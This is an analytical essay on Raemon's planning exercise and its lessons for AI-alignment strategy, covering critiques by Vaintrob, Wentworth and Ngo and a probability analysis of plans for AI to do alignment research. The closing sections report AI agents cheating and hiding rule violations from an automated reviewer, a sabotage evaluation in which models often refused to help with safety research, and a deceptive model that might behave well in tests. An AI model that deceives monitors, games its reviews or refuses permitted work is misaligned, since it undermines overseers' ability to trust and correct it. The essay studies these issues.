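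Raemon originally sketched a randomised trial in which participants would spend months on hard problems from very different fields, in random order, predicting as they went whether their approach would work. If the training transferred, people would do better on a given problem when it came late in the programme than when it came early, and better than a control group. By 2025 he still thought this was the right thing to aspire to, but he gave it lower priority. A trial would take up a lot of clever people's time and show only what works on average, whereas he thinks people mostly want to know whether the training helps them in their own job.

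He is right about the cost. A simple two-group trial needs about 26 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and about 130 per group for an effect of 0.35. His other reason is weaker. People who judge the training by how their own work is going have nothing to compare it with, so they must rely on the same sense of progress that misled Raemon in his physics problem. With an average from similar people, they could at least judge how far to trust that sense.

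A reader who later nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* for LessWrong's annual review thought the training was probably worthwhile but said Raemon seemed not to have continued it. Another reader said that since reading the essay on optimistic assumptions, they more often remembered to check their thinking for hope.

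## What the exercise implies for AI risk plans

Raemon wants better training because he thinks people who work on AI risk can't yet tell which work will help. Researchers rely on "research taste", an intuitive judgement of which directions will be fruitful, which they get from mentors and years of trial and error. Raemon expects most researchers to have decent taste within their own field, but he doubts that it carries over to fields they haven't mastered. He mentions the stereotype of the brilliant physicist who assumes that a physicist's simplifications will work everywhere. Some alignment researchers have run good experiments or produced interesting theory, but he sees no direct evidence that this productivity is relevant to superintelligent AI. He writes "I think we are guessing" about what good taste would be in this area.

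Raemon thinks this should scare theorists, machine-learning researchers and policy workers, for different reasons. Theorists who work on the hardest parts of the problem get weak feedback or none. People who experiment on current AI systems get plenty of feedback, but it may not apply to superintelligent agents. Much of it also helps make AI more capable, which he thinks brings the danger closer. People in policy can see some levers of power, but not how they fit together or whether they connect to long-term safety.

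The exercise best supports Raemon's warning to theorists. Someone designing a scheme for an AI that nobody has built is in much the same position as a player who isn't allowed to touch the level. His warning to experimenters is based more on a physics problem he tried, where he felt he was making progress but got the wrong answer. He offers no separate evidence for policy. He admits that "be scared" isn't very useful advice, so the essay ends with suggestions for researchers.

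### Does it count against doom too?

A commenter thought the results could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If people should distrust alignment plans because planning is hard, they should also distrust arguments for doom, because abstract reasoning about unfamiliar domains is hard too. Someone else pointed out that arguments for a good outcome have the same problem. The commenter agreed, and said the point was that such results can support many conclusions, depending on what a person already believes.

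One reply was that the errors Raemon saw all favoured whatever the participants' plans required. General unreliability would be a reason to be less certain about everything, but a bias towards one's own plans is a reason to demand much stronger evidence that a plan will work. This seems right, though some plans depend on pessimistic assumptions. A campaign to halt AI development makes sense only if the danger is great, and nothing in the exercise suggests that campaigners would judge that assumption any better than the three researchers judged theirs.

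Another reply drew on cryptography, where overconfident people keep designing their own systems and other people keep finding major flaws in them. Cryptographers conclude that a new system will probably work badly, rather than that it is equally likely to work well or badly. Many parts have to be right at once. If there are ten, and each has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that the whole system works is

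0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%.

But this counts against any outcome that requires several things to happen, and a disaster may require several too. Perhaps AI has to become powerful enough, end up with bad aims, get a chance to act on them and overcome any attempt to stop it. Multiplying four 70% chances gives only 24%. The calculation also leaves out backups. If each of the ten parts had an independent backup that was just as unreliable, each pair would fail 9% of the time, and the whole system would work about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

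Backups are less likely to be independent if something is looking for weaknesses in them. A third commenter compared building a bridge, which only has to withstand physics, with building a prison, which people try to escape. They thought a deliberately tricky puzzle was more like the prison, and that people's first plans would succeed much more often in a bridge-building game. How far the exercise applies to AI therefore depends partly on whether the AI would work against the plan, which is one of the main things people disagree about.

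Raemon admitted to some confirmation bias. He said he had realised only later that the sessions should also make people pessimistic about theoretical attempts to sidestep modern machine learning and get the hard problem right on the first try, and he says he then added this to the essay. He didn't accept that leaving out arguments for doom was a further sign of bias, because he had been watching people make plans. His own probability of doom was "somewhere between 10% and 90%".

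### Avoiding one-shot problems

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *Alignment is not all you need*, objects to the lesson that some readers took from the exercise. If people are bad at solving complicated problems in one shot, he thinks they should try to avoid having to do so rather than try harder at it. He would give up on worlds where nobody learns anything new before the decisive step, because succeeding there without superhuman help is basically impossible. He also thinks trying to succeed in such worlds can do harm, since many failed movements had leaders who believed they had found the perfect solution and would sacrifice everything for it.

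Vaintrob was responding to a writer who had looked for plans covering the whole of AI safety and found none that were very clear. He strongly disagreed that researchers should look for such plans. He argued that nobody knows what kinds of misalignment advanced AI will have or what guarantees researchers will eventually be able to give, and that the field takes in new ideas within months. Someone who plans the whole path now can use only ideas that people have already worked out, and so commits to the current way of thinking. Vaintrob would rather have researchers form several rough pictures of the future and try to understand AI better. He thought they could do useful work before they could fully explain how it would save the world.

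Raemon replied that he thought he had already accounted for this criticism by the time he wrote the essay. He agreed that real plans won't run from start to finish, but he still thinks people need to plan. He asks for a clear story of how a piece of work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem. He plans to the end of his current cycle of acting and learning, then as concretely as he can to the end of the project, assuming no major surprises. After that, he pictures how the results would help the world. He expects to be surprised and to change course, but he thinks people who never picture the later stages will waste effort in predictable ways.

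Vaintrob answered that, if he had understood correctly, they largely agreed. He had been annoyed more by responses that told alignment researchers to get better at one-shot puzzles because nothing was more important than by Raemon's essay itself. He still seems to value the skill less than Raemon does. At his middle-school chess club, people stressed the rule against touching pieces while planning, but strong players in friendly games constantly moved them to show each other ideas, even though they could follow the game in their heads just as well. Vaintrob thinks that tracking a long sequence of moves is mostly what novices work on, and that science advances through better ideas and intuitions.

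Their agreement doesn't settle whether anyone can avoid the part of alignment that has to work the first time. A commenter on the original essay argued that a problem is probably impossible if it demands a complete plan that works the first time, and that people should do something else. Others replied that there may be nothing easier to do. Someone may have to build an AI smarter than people to verify a plan for aligning it, and there may be no second try if the plan is wrong. Tests on weaker systems help only as far as the results carry over to the smarter one.

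Raemon thinks both sides have an urgent point. He is frustrated with pessimists who resist breaking the problem into parts they can test, and with experimenters who are satisfied because testing parts seems feasible.

### Flinching from hard problems

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the exercise to support a harsher claim in *The Field of AI Alignment*, that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. He partly attributes this to selection. A newcomer who takes on a hard problem may correctly see that they are getting nowhere and leave, while one who chose an easy problem has results to show and keeps getting funded.

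Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers flinch from hard problems. His invented example is Carol, who studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She notices that tampering with the sensors could make problems undetectable. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to easier problems. She then justifies the choice afterwards, and may, for example, introduce a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. Wentworth says that Raemon's workshop "apparently reproduced this phenomenon very reliably".

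The words do match, but Raemon's sessions don't show a flinch. The three researchers kept trying to solve the level in front of them instead of switching to an easier problem. They also knew that the level had a solution, so they had a better reason for their assumptions than Carol has. Simplifying isn't a mistake in itself, because Carol can study the case where the sensors work without believing that they always will. She makes the participants' error only if she comes to think they probably will because her research needs them to.

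Wentworth apologises in advance for speculating about what goes on in other people's heads. One later reviewer gave the post −4 points, saying it got checkable facts wrong and that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on. Another called armchair psychologising about opponents their least favourite kind of LessWrong post. A third gave it +4 and praised its account of flinching, but thought people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the problem.

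The point about prioritisation is the most damaging. Wentworth mostly assumes that the field is avoiding the hard problems, and links to other posts for the argument. If researchers are right to choose tractable problems, flinching isn't needed to explain why they do.

### Motivated reasoning at AI companies

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a related accusation in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more powerful, and that motivated reasoning kept many of them from noticing. "Pessimization" is his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals.

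People who justify work by the difference it makes have to imagine what would have happened without it, and they can choose among many such stories. Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument, that leaving computing power or easy improvements unused could lead to a dangerous rush of progress later, so it is safer to use them up now. According to Ngo, people applied this argument to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other part would hold things back. They also argued that someone else would build the systems anyway, but Ngo points out that the main candidates were also researchers who said they cared about alignment and were using the same excuse.

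In Ngo's account too, people find a doubtful belief plausible because what they are doing depends on it. But Raemon's participants had little at stake beyond a puzzle, whereas Ngo is writing about people, including himself, with jobs, prestige and a strong wish to matter. The temptation is probably at least as strong when a career is at stake, though Ngo infers people's motives from history and memory and has no test like Raemon's.

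Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check, replied that he would have made many of the same choices as the people Ngo criticises, and that he should change what he does if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted a more careful accounting of the benefits, such as that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that people can monitor something close to the models' reasoning in ordinary language. Ngo answered that he didn't think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that he was more concerned with how people had reasoned. Another commenter thought that motivated reasoning explains less than Ngo claims, because people who start from different assumptions about AI can disagree this much without being biased.

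Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Raemon knew within minutes that his participants' assumptions were false, but nobody can check how the past decade would have gone without alignment researchers at AI companies. Ngo's charge of bias would be stronger if he could show that the arguments were bad at the time, not just convenient. Marks works for one of these companies, so he has a stake in the answer too.

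### An example: AI that does alignment research

Marks and Ngo also disagree about whether AI systems should do much of the alignment research. Anthropic is among the companies studying whether models can help align themselves. Marks describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI must not take over and must be useful enough to help people make the next one safe. Ngo objects that a model trained to be good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more powerful.

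The plan is a convenient one on which to try Raemon's advice to list foundational assumptions. The list and the probabilities here are an illustration, and come from neither Raemon nor the plan's supporters. The plan assumes that:

- AI can do the research;
- someone can judge whether the research is good;
- the AI will do it in good faith.

There is good evidence that AI can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Each agent had up to 48 hours to propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, see its scores and try again. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced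 researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The 28 researchers were, in effect, doing one-shot planning, since they had up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to try it and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also chose failures that existing tests can measure, and left out work that is harder to check, such as uncovering a model's knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

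The evidence on judging research is much less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of what AI agents can do.

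People could do the judging instead, but that is harder than the 77% suggests. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussing them with a colleague, and only pairs with clearly different scores. Before discussion, estimated agreement was 53%. The test also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposed research would work. If Raemon is right that everyone is guessing about good taste, a model could score 100% by making the same wrong guesses as the researchers.

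Results on whether AI models work in good faith are mixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent hid a rule violation from the automated reviewer. They excluded those runs, but their monitoring may have missed other cheating.

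Suppose a supporter gives each assumption 70%, the figure Raemon's participants kept using. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.7³ = 34%.

Someone who has considered the assumptions one at a time may still feel about 70% sure of the whole plan. The real figure could be higher than the one you get by multiplying their probabilities together, because the assumptions can partly stand in for each other. For instance, a reliable judge would make good faith less important. If either one were enough, the plan's chance would be 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²), or 64%. But in the version Marks describes, the plan also has to keep working as models change. Even if each generation had a 95% chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be only about 60%.

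Supporters can reply that they don't have to bet on all these assumptions in advance, because they can test each one on today's models, fix what goes wrong, and test again on the next generation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Raemon's participants would have done much better if they could have tried a few moves first.

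How much this helps depends on what the developers learn from each failure. In a commentary on OpenAI's account, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that the approach can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they keep patching symptoms, he says, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Ngo objects to Marks that nobody has a solid signal of how close an AI is to taking over, so people can keep believing the plan is working until it fails.

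That objection is strongest for good faith, since a model that means to deceive its developers has a reason to behave well in tests, but an AI that can't do the research will usually get a low score. Supporters can guard against the participants' mistake by writing down beforehand which results would lower their 70%, and by how much. Some of those results already exist for judging research, and a supporter who was counting on models to judge research should now be well below 70%.
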